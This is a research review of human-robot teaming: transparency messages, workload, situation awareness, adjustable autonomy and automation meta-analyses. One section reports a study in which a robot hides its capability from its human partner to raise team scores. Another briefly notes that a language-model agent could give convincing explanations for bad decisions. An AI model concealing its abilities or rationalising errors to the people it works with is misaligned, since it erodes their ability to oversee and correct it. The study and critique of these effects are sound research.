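This design could not locate a peak, even with precise results, because both navigators had the same authority. It tests whether people coordinate differently with a robot than with a person when both give the same advice, and the lower trust and longer stops suggest that they do. To study autonomy, an experimenter could keep the robot and vary its authority, from answering questions to choosing the route and sending the commander from room to room.

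## Can robots explain themselves without adding to the workload?

Messages from a robot can make its behavior easier to follow, but reading them takes time. In the fan-out example, each parts robot worked for 120 seconds and then needed 30 seconds of help, so the technician could run five. If each robot also sends a message every 20 seconds while it works, and each message takes three seconds to read, the technician spends another 18 seconds per robot reading in each cycle. Each robot then takes up 32% of the technician's time instead of 20%, and the limit falls to three robots.

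The messages may save time too. A technician who already knows where the robot is and why it has stopped can help it sooner. In this example, the messages would have to cut the 30 seconds of help to 7.5 seconds before the technician could run five robots again. They could also be worth reading if they prevented a mistake that wastes a lot of time, such as both partners walking to the far storeroom for the same gearbox. Whether explanations add to the workload therefore depends on what they contain and what people no longer have to find out for themselves.

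### Actions, reasons and predictions

In 2014, Jessie Chen and colleagues at the US Army Research Laboratory proposed the Situation awareness-based Agent Transparency model, which sorts the information an agent can give into three levels. Each level supports one part of situation awareness. Wright, Chen and colleagues (2017), in *Agent Reasoning Transparency*, sum up the levels as what the agent is trying to do, why it does it and what should happen. For the parts robot, the messages might look like this:

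| Level | What the agent reports | Example message |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Its goal, current action and progress | "Going to storeroom 3 for the gearbox" |
| 2 | Its reasons and the constraints on its plan | "Storeroom 3 is the nearest room not yet searched" |
| 3 | The expected outcome and how uncertain it is | "Back in about four minutes; 70% chance that the gearbox is there" |

The reader has to do different things with the information at each level. The technician can take in the robot's destination at a glance, but has to decide what to do about a 70% chance. An interface at one level normally also includes the information from the levels below it, so experimenters who compare levels change both the amount and the kind of information. If people do worse with level 3 than with level 2, the predictions may have confused them, or there may have been too much to read.

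### What people tell each other

Human teammates seem to exchange mostly level 1 information. In Johnson and colleagues' all-human version of Blocks World, twelve people played in teams of two to eight and could talk freely. About 60% of their communication was progress updates and news about blocks, which are both level 1 information.

People talked about different things depending on how closely they had to work together. When the colour sequence was simple, they mainly discussed where the blocks were and who would do what. When it was more complex, they tried to coordinate more often and mainly gave progress updates. A designer could copy this by having a robot report what it has found when its teammates work mostly apart, and what it has just done when their next step depends on that action.

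The evidence is limited, because Johnson and colleagues describe these patterns briefly and give no statistics. Teams of all six sizes would have 28 places in total, so the twelve players must have taken part more than once and may have developed habits that new teams would lack. The same updates might also be more tiring on a screen, because listening while steering an avatar is easier than reading text.

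### A robot that gives reasons

In the virtual search-and-rescue task by Verhagen and colleagues, each participant worked with one of four versions of a robot called RescueBot. The versions sent different messages but otherwise followed the same rules. The silent version sent messages only when it needed help. The reporting version also announced its actions and what it had found. The explaining version added a reason to each message, for example that it was moving to a room because it was the closest unsearched one. The adaptive version gave most reasons only once, and sent only the most important messages when less than five minutes remained.

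Each participant played two games. In the low-dependence game, the participant and RescueBot each had their own four victims to rescue. In the high-dependence game, they shared a list of eight victims, which they had to deliver in order. RescueBot also could not carry critically injured adults or tell boys from girls, so it needed the participant's help. The researchers paused each game twice for SAGAT questions about the robot, and participants rated their workload on the NASA-TLX afterwards.

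| Version of RescueBot | Workload, low dependence | Workload, high dependence | Questions right, low dependence | Questions right, high dependence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Silent | 39 | 45 | 18% | 56% |
| Reporting | 35 | 39 | 42% | 59% |
| Explaining | 30 | 37 | 47% | 71% |
| Adaptive | 34 | 37 | 44% | 69% |

Average workload was highest with the silent robot, so there is no sign that messages added to it, but the differences between versions were not statistically significant. With only 18 people per version, the experiment could have missed a real increase. In the high-dependence game, the 95% confidence interval for the effect of adding reasons, calculated from the published averages, runs from about 13 points less workload to 9 points more.

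Verhagen and colleagues write that earlier experiments also largely found that operators perform better and trust a system more, without a heavier workload, when it shares more of its reasoning. In those experiments the system assisted a human operator, who might have less to keep track of than someone working alongside a robot. None of the experiments measured how well the whole team performed.

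In the low-dependence game, people with the silent robot answered 18% of the questions correctly. Guessing would have produced about 20%, since most questions had five possible answers. After several minutes of working with the robot, these participants apparently knew almost nothing about what it was doing. Those whose robot sent messages got more than twice as many questions right, although their robot was no less autonomous. Silence alone therefore made a large difference, an effect the Blocks World experiment could not test.

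The figures for the high-dependence game are harder to interpret. Even people with the silent robot got 56% right, perhaps because they watched it more closely when they needed it. But the silent robot did ask for help in this game, and three of the eight questions were different. Two of the new questions were about which victims the robot could not carry or identify, and those answers never changed. People were asked what the robot would do next only in the low-dependence game. Some of the apparent rise in awareness may therefore have come from easier questions.

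Comparing the four robots within the same game is safer. When people depended heavily on the robot, only the explaining version produced significantly better awareness than the silent one. The reporting version, which gave no reasons, raised awareness by only three percentage points. People who already follow a robot closely may learn little from being told where it is going, but still need to be told why. This is only a possibility, because the explaining and reporting versions did not differ significantly.

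Better awareness did not clearly lead to better team performance. Teams with the silent robot ranked lowest in both games, but Verhagen and colleagues report a significant effect on performance only for interdependence. In their regression, each additional percentage point of awareness was associated with 0.10 more points of performance in the low-dependence game and 0.27 more in the high-dependence game. At that rate, the 15-point gap in awareness between the explaining and silent robots under high dependence would correspond to about four points of performance out of 100, a benefit that an experiment of this size could easily miss. Good performance may also have improved awareness, since people who were coping well may have had more attention to spare for the robot.

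The results therefore only partly support the claim that opacity, rather than autonomy itself, lowers performance. A robot can become much easier to follow without becoming less autonomous, but it remains uncertain whether the team then performs better.

The messages did change how people divided the work. Participants left more of the victims they had found for the explaining robot to collect than for the silent one. Verhagen and colleagues think this may be because the explaining robot gave its purpose as well as its destination, so participants who read that it was going to collect a victim had no reason to go themselves.

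A robot's messages may create work by prompting people to reply, as well as by giving them more to read. Participants sent more messages when dependence was high, but only if their robot also communicated. They replied quickly by pressing buttons; typing or speaking might have taken up more of the time the robot saved them. In this game, sending more messages was also associated with better team performance.

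The adaptive version suggests a way to reduce how much people have to read. It left out repeated reasons and, late in the game, less important reports, yet people were almost as aware as with the version that always explained. Other experiments with Blocks World for Teams also suggest that sharing more information does not always help. Verhagen and colleagues report that Li, Sun and Miller found that when a task needed joint actions, an agent that shared only its goals was more effective than one that also shared what it knew about the world. Harbers and colleagues found that explanations improved people's experience of the game but did not always improve team performance.

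### Information that saves the reader a job

*Find My Friend* (Zhang, You and colleagues, 2024) varied both autonomy and transparency in a simulated self-driving car. The driver gave the car a photograph of a friend, and both looked for the friend among the pedestrians on a city street. Someone then had to decide to stop and park.

The researchers ran two studies. In one, 28 drivers spotted the friend before the car did, and either took over the steering or pressed a button that told the car to park there. In the other, the car found the friend first. Its 31 drivers either had to approve the change of destination or let the car go ahead without asking. Every driver also tried three displays, based on the three levels of Chen's model:

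| Display | While searching for the friend | After changing destination |
|---|---|---|
| Level 1 | A frame around each pedestrian the car scans | A notice that the destination has changed |
| Level 2 | Marks showing who matches the photograph and who doesn't | Also gives the location |
| Level 3 | Also shows how similar each person is, as a percentage | Also gives the expected parking place and time |

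More autonomy reduced workload in both studies. Drivers reported less visual demand and time pressure when they told the car to park than when they took over. They also reported less visual demand and stress when the car went ahead by itself than when it asked for approval.

The fullest display did not add to the workload either. Although it showed more information, it reduced visual demand, auditory demand and time pressure in both studies compared with the simplest display. The extra information left drivers with less to work out. With only a frame around each pedestrian, they had to compare every face with the photograph, but once the car marked who matched, they could check its answer instead. One driver found the percentages useful for looking again at people who were nearly a match.

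A message such as "searching storeroom 3" helps the technician only if they would otherwise have gone to look for the robot or need to plan around it. In the car, by contrast, the display helped with a task drivers were already doing, which may be why information reduced their workload so consistently.

Zhang and colleagues recommend combining the highest autonomy with the highest transparency, but their evidence for this is weaker than it sounds. They never compared all four ways of sharing control in a single study, and they tested full autonomy only in the study where the car found the friend first. In that study, neither autonomy nor the display had a significant effect on satisfaction or usability. Some drivers liked having nothing to do, while others wanted to confirm the car's choice in case it had picked the wrong person. The statistics for the takeover study also imply 31 participants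 instead of the reported 28, and the paper does not explain the difference.

The two studies measured only drivers' questionnaire answers, so they do not test whether opacity lowers performance. The researchers found no sign that the benefit of a fuller display depended on how autonomous the car was. If autonomy makes an agent opaque, transparency might be expected to help people more when the agent decides more. But each scenario lasted only about 72 seconds and the car never chose the wrong person, so drivers had little chance to lose track of what it was doing, or to suffer if they did.

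### When more explanation makes people less careful

Trust rose with transparency in both the rescue game and the car. Whether more trust is good depends on how often the agent is right. Wright and colleagues' experiments with an agent called RoboLeader included wrong suggestions, so they could test whether explanations helped people notice the errors.

In the main experiment, 60 people each supervised a convoy of three vehicles: their own, a drone and an unmanned ground vehicle. RoboLeader suggested 18 detours over three missions, and six of these were mistakes. Participants could check the suggestions against a map of possible hazards and against messages from a commander, who sometimes reported that a route was safe again. They also had to watch the vehicles' cameras for threats and answer questions about the mission.

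There were three groups of 20 participants. RoboLeader gave the first group only its suggestion. It gave the second group the suggestion and the reason for it, such as a hazard on the current route. It gave the third group both of these and the age of the information, for example one, four or six hours.

| Average result | Suggestion only | With reason | With reason and age of information |
|---|---|---|---|
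| Wrong suggestions accepted (of 6) | 3.25 | 1.14 | 2.65 |
| Correct decisions (of 18) | 14.1 | 15.7 | 14.7 |
| Seconds per decision | 7.6 | 7.5 | 8.1 |
| Trust (scale of 12 to 84) | 58.6 | 54.4 | 61.6 |

People who saw only RoboLeader's suggestions accepted more than half of the wrong ones. Those who also saw the reasons accepted significantly fewer, because a reason gives people something to check. If RoboLeader suggests a detour to avoid fog, and the commander has just reported that the fog has cleared, the participant can see that the detour is unnecessary. People who saw reasons did not reject significantly more good suggestions, so they had not simply become more suspicious.

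Adding the age of the information undid much of this benefit, as participants who saw it accepted significantly more wrong suggestions than those who saw only the reason. Wright and colleagues think the extra detail was ambiguous, because a six-hour-old report of a hazard might still be true and participants had no rule for deciding. They may have responded by leaving the decision to RoboLeader, a form of complacency.

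The group with the most information reported less time pressure and frustration than the group that saw only reasons. These differences did not meet the strict statistical threshold that the researchers used because they were testing several parts of the workload score. If the differences are real, they may be a bad sign. As in the drone experiment, workload may have been lower partly because people had stopped checking.

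Trust in RoboLeader was lowest in the group that made the best decisions, and significantly lower than in the group that also saw the age of the information. RoboLeader was wrong a third of the time, so some distrust was sensible. So higher trust in the car or in RescueBot does not show that people relied on them appropriately, because neither experiment tested how people reacted to bad advice.

Reading RoboLeader's reasons had no clear drawbacks. Overall workload did not differ significantly between the groups, and neither did three eye-tracking measures of mental effort, though only 36 people had complete eye-tracking data. Participants who saw reasons took about as long over each decision and found as many threats on the cameras as those who saw only suggestions, and they raised fewer false alarms.

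However, once a participant acknowledged a suggestion, the simulation paused until they accepted or rejected it, so they could read and think without missing a threat. A real convoy would have kept moving. The groups were also only large enough to reliably detect medium-to-large differences.

RoboLeader's reasons largely stopped helping when people had better information of their own. In a second experiment, participants could see possible hazards on the suggested detour as well as on the original route. The reasons had little effect on complacency, and differences between individuals mattered more. Showing the age of the information still seemed to encourage complacency, as people performed worse and decided faster. A technician with a reliable list of empty rooms may similarly gain little from hearing why the robot chose one.

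RescueBot and RoboLeader both used messages that researchers had prepared. An agent that writes its explanations with a language model can adapt them to the reader and answer questions, but it can also give a convincing reason for a bad decision. Such an agent could look excellent in a test that includes only good decisions. To show whether the explanations help people catch mistakes, the test would need to include some, as the RoboLeader experiments did.

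### When hiding an ability helps the team

Explaining itself can also slow a robot down. In *Should Collaborative Robots be Transparent?*, Sagheb, Gandhi and Losey (2023) study robots that communicate only through their actions. A robot might, for example, move its arm in an exaggerated curve to show a person which block it is reaching for. This takes longer, so the researchers ask when the team would do better if the robot just did the task.

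They treat the problem as a game in which the person and the robot share the same reward, but only the robot knows how capable it is. In one example, the pair moves together along a line, starting at position 0.6. A block at position 0 is worth one point, and a block at position 2 is worth two. The pair has five moves. On each move, the person can shift the pair by 0.2 in either direction, and the robot can shift it by 0.1. A capable robot can move either way, while a limited one can only move towards the near block. The person thinks there is a 20% chance the robot is capable.

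If the person and the robot both head for the far block from the start, they cover up to 1.5 in five moves and just reach it. If the person waits even one move to see what the robot does, they run out of moves at 1.9. So the person would have to commit to the far block without knowing whether the robot can help. Committing has an expected reward of 0.2 × 2 = 0.4 points, because with a limited robot the pair reach neither block. Heading for the near block gives a certain reward of 1. A capable robot therefore does best to head for the near block too, as a limited one would, and the person never learns which kind it is.

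The result depends on how quickly the person learns. Someone who can judge the robot's ability from a single move could start towards the far block and turn back if the robot proved limited. There would still be time to reach the near block, so the expected reward would be 0.2 × 2 + 0.8 × 1 = 1.2 points. A person who needs several moves to judge the robot's ability doesn't have this option. In simulations, Sagheb and colleagues found that hiding the robot's ability was more often the best policy when the interaction was short or the person learned slowly. With more time, the robot could use a few moves to show what it could do.

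Two studies then tested this with people. Online, 30 participants shared control of a simulated car for three moves at a time. In a laboratory, 13 participants took turns with a robot arm to build towers of six blocks. A capable arm could lift large and small blocks, and a limited one could lift only small blocks. In both studies, teams scored significantly higher when the robot hid its ability than when it revealed it. The tower builders correctly identified the robot's ability 75% of the time when the robot revealed it, but only 48% of the time when the robot hid it, which is no better than guessing. Participants showed no clear preference for either robot.

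The scoring partly explains the result with the towers. Pairs gained half a point for picking matching blocks and lost half a point otherwise, while a taller block added only a tenth of a point. Predicting the robot's next choice therefore mattered far more than knowing what it could lift. The robot that hid its ability always picked the same block, which Sagheb and colleagues think may have made it easier to predict. People knew less about this robot's abilities but possibly more about what it would do next, so it may have been the less opaque of the two in the sense used for Blocks World.

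The statistics also make the advantage look more certain than it is. The researchers treated the 180 pairs of results from the 30 online participants as independent, although each person contributed six. They did the same with the smaller group of tower builders. They did not measure workload, so the experiments cannot show whether the more predictable robot was also less tiring to work with.

In these experiments, the robot could reveal its ability only by giving up a useful move or choosing a block its partner did not expect. If it could have sent messages, a note on a screen reading "small blocks only" would have taken a second to read and left every move free for building the tower.

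## Does it help to change the level of autonomy during the task?

Most of the experiments described so far kept each agent at one level of autonomy for a whole task, but the best level may change during a job. In the simple model of management burden and opacity, the best level was 20/c, where c increased with how much the technician and the robot depended on each other. If they fetch parts for separate benches in the morning, c might be 20, so the best level is 1 and the robot should decide everything. If they build the same gearbox in the afternoon, c might be 80, and the best level falls to 0.25. If the robot stayed at full autonomy, the team would lose 80 minutes per job instead of 35. But the model ignores the effort of changing the level and the confusion that a change can cause.

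### Who changes the level?

Autonomy is *adaptable* if the human changes its level and *adaptive* if the system does. According to *Adaptive Automation for Human-Robot Teaming in Future Command and Control Systems* (Parasuraman, Barnes and Cosenzo, 2007), an adaptive system can react to critical events, the operator's performance, physiological signals such as heart rate, a model's prediction that the operator will soon struggle, or a combination of these.

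Suppose the parts robot has two settings. On the low setting, the technician names each storeroom, while on the high one the robot chooses the rooms and parts itself. The robot starts the afternoon on the low setting, and at three o'clock a customer phones with an urgent order.

If the robot is adaptable, the technician has to notice they are falling behind, stop, decide whether the robot can handle the rest of the list, and change the setting. They know the robot will act differently because they made the change. When the rush is over, they have to remember to change the setting back and find out what the robot has fetched.

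If the robot is adaptive, its software might switch to the high setting after two minutes without an answer from the technician. The technician then doesn't have to choose the setting, but may still think the robot is waiting in storeroom 1 and walk to storeroom 3 for a bracket it has already collected. When the software later switches back, the robot may stop in a corridor and wait for an order the technician doesn't know it needs.

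### Workload against unpredictability

*Designing for flexible interaction between humans and automation* (Miller and Parasuraman, 2007) describes a trade-off between workload and unpredictability. A person who decides when to use automation has more to do, while a system that decides for itself is harder to predict. The same trade-off applies to each decision within a task, such as which storeroom to search.

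When a robot is more competent, delegating to it saves more work and its unpredictability matters less. In *Delegation Architectures*, Miller points out that supervisors can hand over more work to a capable subordinate, but must give more explicit instructions and watch more closely when they doubt the subordinate's abilities. If the robot picks up the wrong bracket on one trip in five, the technician has to name the shelf every time or check every delivery. If it makes that mistake on one trip in a hundred, "fetch the brackets" and an occasional check may be enough. The technician still can't predict the robot's route, but this matters less when the robot almost always brings the right bracket.

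However, people may deal worse with the errors that remain. Parasuraman, Barnes and Cosenzo describe an experiment by Rovira and colleagues in which software recommended which enemy unit to engage and was right either 60% or 80% of the time. When it was wrong, people's decisions became much less accurate. This effect was stronger with the more reliable software, apparently because people had come to rely on it. Software that only listed facts, such as the distances between units, did not cause the same drop.

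Unpredictability is one part of opacity. The apple-picking robot chose its arm's path at random, so even someone who could see what it was doing couldn't predict it. The Blocks World agent followed a simple rule, but players couldn't see where it was or which rooms it had searched. A better display would have helped those players more than the person picking apples. Adaptive autonomy adds unpredictability because people can't be sure who will make the next decision. A screen can show the current setting, but it can't reliably show a future change that depends on how busy the technician will be in two minutes.

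Miller (2014) argues in *Delegation and transparency* that automation cannot save people any mental work if they have to know everything it does and why. Miller proposes that what the automation communicates should depend on what the person has delegated. A technician who has ordered a robot to "search the storerooms on this floor" already knows roughly what to expect, so the robot could report only what it finds and any need to leave the floor.

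### Ordering "overfly target"

Playbook is a delegation interface, which lets people give automation broad or detailed orders, as a supervisor would instruct a human subordinate. It is named after a sports team's book of plays, in which a short call stands for a plan the whole team knows.

One of Miller's examples is a play called "Overfly target", in which a drone flies close to a target and photographs it. An operator can order the whole play and leave the software to choose an aircraft, get it airborne and plan its route. They can also order the stages separately, starting with "Achieve Airborne", then "Fly to Target". If the route matters, perhaps because part of the area is dangerous, they can specify each waypoint.

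An early prototype for planning attacks with several unmanned aircraft required little input for a broad order. The operator chose a type of mission, such as putting an airfield out of use, and then had to specify a target, home base, staging point and rendezvous point. Miller reports that as few as five selections could produce a workable plan. The operator could add details, such as which aircraft to use, and the software would report if the plan was impossible, for example because the target was too far away for the available fuel.

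With this kind of interface, the order sets the level of autonomy, so people don't have to choose it separately. They can also save detailed instructions for the parts of a task where a surprise would do harm. A technician might tell the parts robot to fetch everything on the list but to stay out of the paint room. However, the prototype was for planning before take-off, when operators have more time to think than during a mission.

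### Capture the flag with up to eight robots

*A flexible delegation-type interface enhances system performance in human supervision* (Parasuraman, Galster and colleagues, 2005) tested a simple version of Playbook in RoboFlag, a simulated game of capture the flag. Each player supervised up to eight robots against an equal number of opponents. The player could steer robots from waypoint to waypoint or call plays, which the robots carried out automatically.

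In the first experiment, the opponent was unpredictably offensive or defensive. The delegation interface helped players succeed more often and finish sooner. In the second, players did best when they could use both plays and waypoints, but their workload was slightly higher. This is the most direct test of adaptable autonomy of the three. Miller and Parasuraman's argument predicts the increase in workload, but it was small enough that performance still improved.

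The third experiment compared eight interfaces, which Furukawa's *Human Cognitive Simulation for Evaluation of Human-Robot Interface* describes in detail. Plays included circling in defence and patrolling the border, while "superplays" set the strategy for a group of robots to offence, defence or a mixture.

| Robots that receive each order | Interfaces tested |
|---|---|
| One | Waypoints only; plays only |
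| All | Waypoints only; superplays only |
| As many as the player selects | Waypoints only; plays only; superplays only; all three kinds of order |

The four interfaces in the bottom row counted as flexible. Players performed better with these than with the restricted ones when they had four robots, but not when they had eight. They reported a higher workload with eight robots than with four, and a higher workload with only waypoints than with plays or superplays.

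Furukawa suggests that with eight robots, the work of choosing among so many options cancelled out their benefit. Furukawa's computer simulation of a player produced a similar pattern, with a high workload for the most flexible interface, especially with eight robots. But because the simulation assumed that decisions take longer with more options and that players must step in more often with eight robots, it shows only that the explanation is plausible.

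The comparison is also weaker evidence about adaptable autonomy than it seems, because only the last of the four flexible interfaces let players switch between waypoints, plays and superplays during the game. The other three let players choose how many robots received an order, but not how broad the order was.

### Agents that change their own autonomy

Adaptive systems can reduce workload while providing less automation overall. Parasuraman, Barnes and Cosenzo cite a 1997 experiment by Hilburn and colleagues, who gave military air traffic controllers software that worked out descent paths for aircraft. Pupil and heart-rate measurements indicated lower workload when the software came on only in heavy traffic than when it was on all the time.

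They also ran a simulation in which people supervised a drone and a ground robot, answered messages and watched a map for changes. One version gave everyone software that identified targets for them. An adaptive version gave it only to people who were noticing fewer than half of the changes. Workload was lower in both versions than without the software. People in the adaptive version noticed the most changes and knew the most about enemy threats. Giving less help to people who were already coping therefore did no apparent harm. The experiment did not test letting people turn on the software themselves.

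*An Evaluation of Situational Autonomy for Human-AI Collaboration in a Shared Workspace* (Salikutluk et al., 2024) compared an adaptive agent with four fixed levels of autonomy. Its 50 participants played a computer game in which a person and a robot sorted books, documents and rubbish in an office. They had to cooperate because only the person could pick up documents and only the robot could fetch the labels for them. Either could answer the doorbell to accept a delivery, but participants could not see it when their avatar faced the other way.

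When the robot ran out of books to sort, for example, it stood idle with no autonomy, asked what to do with low autonomy, suggested a task with moderate autonomy, and started one with high autonomy. The fifth version, called situational, switched between these levels by fixed rules. For example, it brought a label if it was confident which colour the person needed, and otherwise asked. Participants could give the robot orders in every version. Each condition had ten participants, who played three eight-minute games.

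| Average result | None | Low | Moderate | High | Situational |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Team score | 206 | 197 | 203 | 211 | 220 |
| Commands given by the person | 30 | 31 | 19 | 16 | 17.5 |
| Robot's questions and suggestions per game | 0 | 73 | 38 | 5 | 21 |
| "The agent is intelligent" (out of 5) | 2.1 | 2.1 | 2.6 | 2.6 | 3.6 |
| "The agent is autonomous" (out of 5) | 1.4 | 2.0 | 2.8 | 4.1 | 3.2 |

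Salikutluk and colleagues write that teams performed best with the situational robot, but none of the differences in score were significant. Teams scored about a quarter of a standard deviation higher with it than with the high-autonomy robot. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference that small, the researchers would have needed about 250 independent scores in each condition. They also based the situational robot's rules partly on a pilot study with a similar version of the game, so it might do less well in an unfamiliar task.

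Teams accepted significantly more deliveries with either the situational robot or the robot with fixed high autonomy than with the three less autonomous robots. The first two could answer the door without asking, so the benefit came from letting the robot act on its own, not from changing its autonomy during the task.

The situational robot seemed more intelligent to participants than the other robots, but only its difference from the robot with no autonomy was statistically significant. The robot with moderate autonomy had the highest average ratings for helpfulness and capability, though those differences were small.

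Salikutluk and colleagues did not measure workload or situation awareness. The number of commands fell by almost half between no autonomy and high autonomy, but the robot's questions also took up attention. The robot with low autonomy asked a question roughly every seven seconds, and participants responded to only 27% of them. Some said they had missed messages because they were concentrating on their own work. Participants also disliked suggestions to change what they were doing, especially when they were already about to do the suggested task.

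A wider comparison favours adjustable autonomy. *Teaming With Technology*, by Jessica Johnson (2025; not the Johnson of the Blocks World experiment), combined 35 studies that compared adjustable autonomy with manual work or fixed automation. On average, workload was about half a standard deviation lower with adjustable autonomy, and task performance was about a third of a standard deviation better. Some of the benefit may come from having automation at all, because the analysis mixed comparisons against manual work with comparisons against fixed automation. It also combined systems that changed the level of autonomy themselves with systems that let the user change it, so it does not settle who should control the level.

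### Should the system ask first?

An adaptive system can decide when help is needed but leave the final choice to the human. *Designing Adaptive Automation for Aviation* (Vogl, Atchley and colleagues, 2025) tested this at the US Army Aeromedical Research Laboratory. Twenty-four Army aviators worked on several computer tasks at once while software estimated their workload and offered to automate some of the work. The automation took over either only with the pilot's consent (voluntary handoffs) or regardless of consent (forced handoffs). The display either showed what the automation was doing and why, or left this out. Each aviator tried all four combinations.

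Voluntary handoffs helped pilots keep their understanding of the situation when control changed hands, which was the largest effect reported. Pilots also relied on the automation more appropriately and spent less time checking tasks it had taken over. Combining voluntary handoffs with the simpler display produced the best overall results, including lower workload, so any extra work from asking for consent did not cancel out the benefits.

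The fuller display increased workload, contrary to the researchers' expectations. Pilots also understood and anticipated the situation better without it. In the experiments with RescueBot and the self-driving car, extra information showed no sign of adding to workload. One possible reason for the difference is that the car's display did part of the driver's search, while busy pilots had to read an additional explanation of why the automation had taken over. Vogl and colleagues also measured workload differently, combining ratings with task performance and physiological signals.

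The study used a desktop test instead of real flight and concerned automation in general rather than a robot teammate. Still, its results suggest that people can lose track of a system that takes over without asking, even when a screen explains what the system is doing. The worst combination was a forced handoff with the fuller display.

Vogl and colleagues recommend voluntary handoffs and a simple display, with explanations available on demand or in selected phases of flight. But letting people choose may not improve their decisions. Tatasciore, Bennett and colleagues found in *Adaptable Automation Transparency* that people used automation more accurately when it was more transparent, but did no better when they chose the level of transparency themselves than when it was fixed.

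Few experiments have directly compared adaptable and adaptive autonomy in robot teams. *Adaptive Human-Agent Teaming* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 133 studies of people working with agents, published between 2007 and 2024, and concluded that researchers often neglect adaptability.

### Choosing at the busiest moment

The main objection to adaptable autonomy is that choosing the level adds a task when people are busiest. Similarly, if air traffic control changes the runway in the last minutes of a descent, the pilots may have to reprogram the flight computer when they have the most to do.

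Suppose the technician takes 20 seconds to put the robot on the high setting, and 40 seconds after the rush to change it back and catch up. If the high setting saves 15 seconds of giving orders each minute, the rush must last at least four minutes for the technician to break even. In a three-minute rush, they save 45 seconds and spend 60. The change could still be worthwhile, because 40 of those 60 seconds come after the rush, when time matters less. But the first 20 come at the start, and a technician who is already overloaded may never change the setting.

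People may also keep the same autonomy setting for other reasons. Salikutluk and colleagues cite a study by Alan and colleagues in which people could choose how much authority to give software that switched their electricity tariff. Half moved to a semi-autonomous setting, the rest stayed at the lowest level, and nobody chose full autonomy.

One option is to decide in advance when the level of autonomy will change. Before the shift, the technician could tell the robot to choose its own rooms whenever a request goes unanswered for two minutes. The robot then makes the change, but under conditions the technician already knows. Parasuraman, Barnes and Cosenzo recommend letting operators set such conditions before a mission, and cite an assistant for Army helicopter pilots as an example. However, people can plan only for events they foresee.

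Another approach is to make the choice quicker, as Playbook does with short calls. The RoboFlag results partly support this, since plays reduced workload compared with waypoints. But the benefit of flexibility disappeared with eight robots, when players most needed help. Shorter calls may therefore need to be combined with fewer options.

Parasuraman, Barnes and Cosenzo also suggest that the system could ask permission to take over, or announce that it will do so unless the operator objects. The Army study supports asking permission, but busy people in the office game ignored many questions. If a technician ignores the robot's message, a robot that needs approval will do nothing, while one that stops only if the technician objects will go ahead, possibly without the technician noticing. For urgent threats to safety, the three researchers would let the system act without permission.

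There is some evidence that people can manage the choice of autonomy level under pressure. Johnson describes experiments by Sauer and colleagues in which people under high stress worked more actively and felt more confident with adaptable automation than with adaptive automation. Systems that stepped in when performance dropped sometimes increased workload, fatigue and anxiety. People may have felt that the takeover was a correction, or worried about when the next takeover would come.

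Letting the system choose the level of autonomy doesn't guarantee help at the right time either. Parasuraman, Barnes and Cosenzo warn that performance measures can take from tens of seconds to many minutes to reveal a problem. An adaptive parts robot that relied on these measures might take over just as the technician's three-minute rush was ending.

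## Do the trade-offs hold up when studies are compared?

Many of the experiments described so far involved only a few dozen people, and several of their key comparisons were inconclusive. Pooling experiments can reveal patterns that each is too small to show. The most debated attempt to do this covers automation in general, including aviation and process control, and only some of the experiments it pooled involved robots.

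### Eighteen experiments with more or less automation

In *Human Performance Consequences of Stages and Levels of Automation* (2014), Onnasch, Wickens and colleagues combined 18 experiments that had each compared at least two degrees of automation. They tested whether more automation helps people more while it works but leaves them worse off when it fails. This pattern is called the *lumberjack effect*, from the idea that taller trees fall harder.

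To compare experiments on different tasks, they needed a common meaning for "more automation". They divided work into four stages: acquiring information, analysing it, selecting an action and carrying it out. A parts robot might scan the shelves, work out where the gearbox probably is, choose a room and drive there. A system has a higher *degree of automation* if it does more at any one stage, helps at a later stage or helps at more stages. These rules can't rank a robot that does all the analysis but never chooses a room against one that does no analysis but sometimes chooses, though none of the 18 experiments made such a comparison.

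Within each experiment, Onnasch and colleagues ranked the versions of the system by degree of automation and by result. Two versions got different ranks for the result only if they differed significantly, and otherwise they tied. Kendall's τ then measures how well the two rankings agree:

τ = (S − O) / √(U₁ × U₂)

S is the number of pairs of versions that are in the same order in both rankings, and O is the number in opposite orders. U₁ is the number of pairs not tied on automation, and U₂ is the number not tied on the result. τ is 1 for perfect agreement and −1 for a complete reversal.

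Suppose a team tries three versions of the parts robot. It is significantly faster with the most automated version than with the other two, which do not differ reliably from each other. Two of the three pairs have the same order on automation and speed, and the third ties on speed, so τ = 2/√(3 × 2) = 0.82. The value would be the same whether the robot saved five seconds or five minutes. Onnasch and colleagues accepted this loss of information because the original papers rarely reported effect sizes. The method also treats an inconclusive comparison as a tie, so small experiments tend to pull the average towards zero.

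| Outcome | Experiments | Average τ | Published one-sided p |
|---|---|---|---|
| Performance while the automation worked | 16 | 0.51 | 0.0005 |
| Performance after the automation failed | 9 | −0.34 | 0.03 |
| Performance on a second task while the automation worked | 8 | 0.29 | 0.04 |
| Self-rated workload | 12 | −0.24 | 0.06 |
| Situation awareness | 11 | −0.29 | 0.05 |

The clearest result is that, while the automation worked, performance improved with more automation in 12 of the 16 experiments and got worse in one. When people had to take over after a failure, performance was worse with more automation in five of nine experiments.

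The evidence that automation reduces workload is weaker than the published result implies. Of 12 experiments, six found lower workload with more automation, two found higher workload, and four found no reliable relationship. The published test statistic (t = −1.28) corresponds to a one-sided p-value of about 0.11, not the reported 0.06. All the tests were one-sided, and with two-sided tests only the improvement in routine performance would be significant at the 5% level.

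The averages also come from partly different sets of experiments, so they don't show whether the people whose workload fell were the ones who lost track of the situation. Only seven of the 18 experiments measured routine performance, self-rated workload and situation awareness together. In three of those seven, more automation went with better performance, lower workload and poorer awareness. Onnasch and colleagues also counted some errors, such as following wrong advice, as signs of poor awareness, so their awareness measure partly measures performance.

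The harm after failures was greatest when automation went from analysing information to selecting actions. For a technician, the robot would go from reporting where the gearbox probably is to deciding where to go. The average τ for performance after a failure was −0.90 for this change, but it came from only two experiments. Onnasch and colleagues suggest that people who choose the actions themselves keep a better grasp of the situation.

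Onnasch and colleagues doubt the simple advice that medium automation is best. In their results, each increase in automation, even from a low level, seemed to improve routine performance and increase the risk after a failure. The best choice then depends on how often the automation fails and how serious each failure is, as in the simple model of management burden and opacity.

### Do professionals show the same pattern?

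Students were the participants in 14 of the 18 experiments. Jamieson and Skraaning argue in *Levels of automation in human factors models for automation design* that the results may hold for tasks a student can learn in a few hours but not for complex work. In the other four experiments, airline pilots performed better with more automation, military personnel planning drone routes performed worse, and neither air traffic controllers nor active-duty military personnel showed a reliable effect. Only the experiment with air traffic controllers measured how professionals performed after the automation failed.

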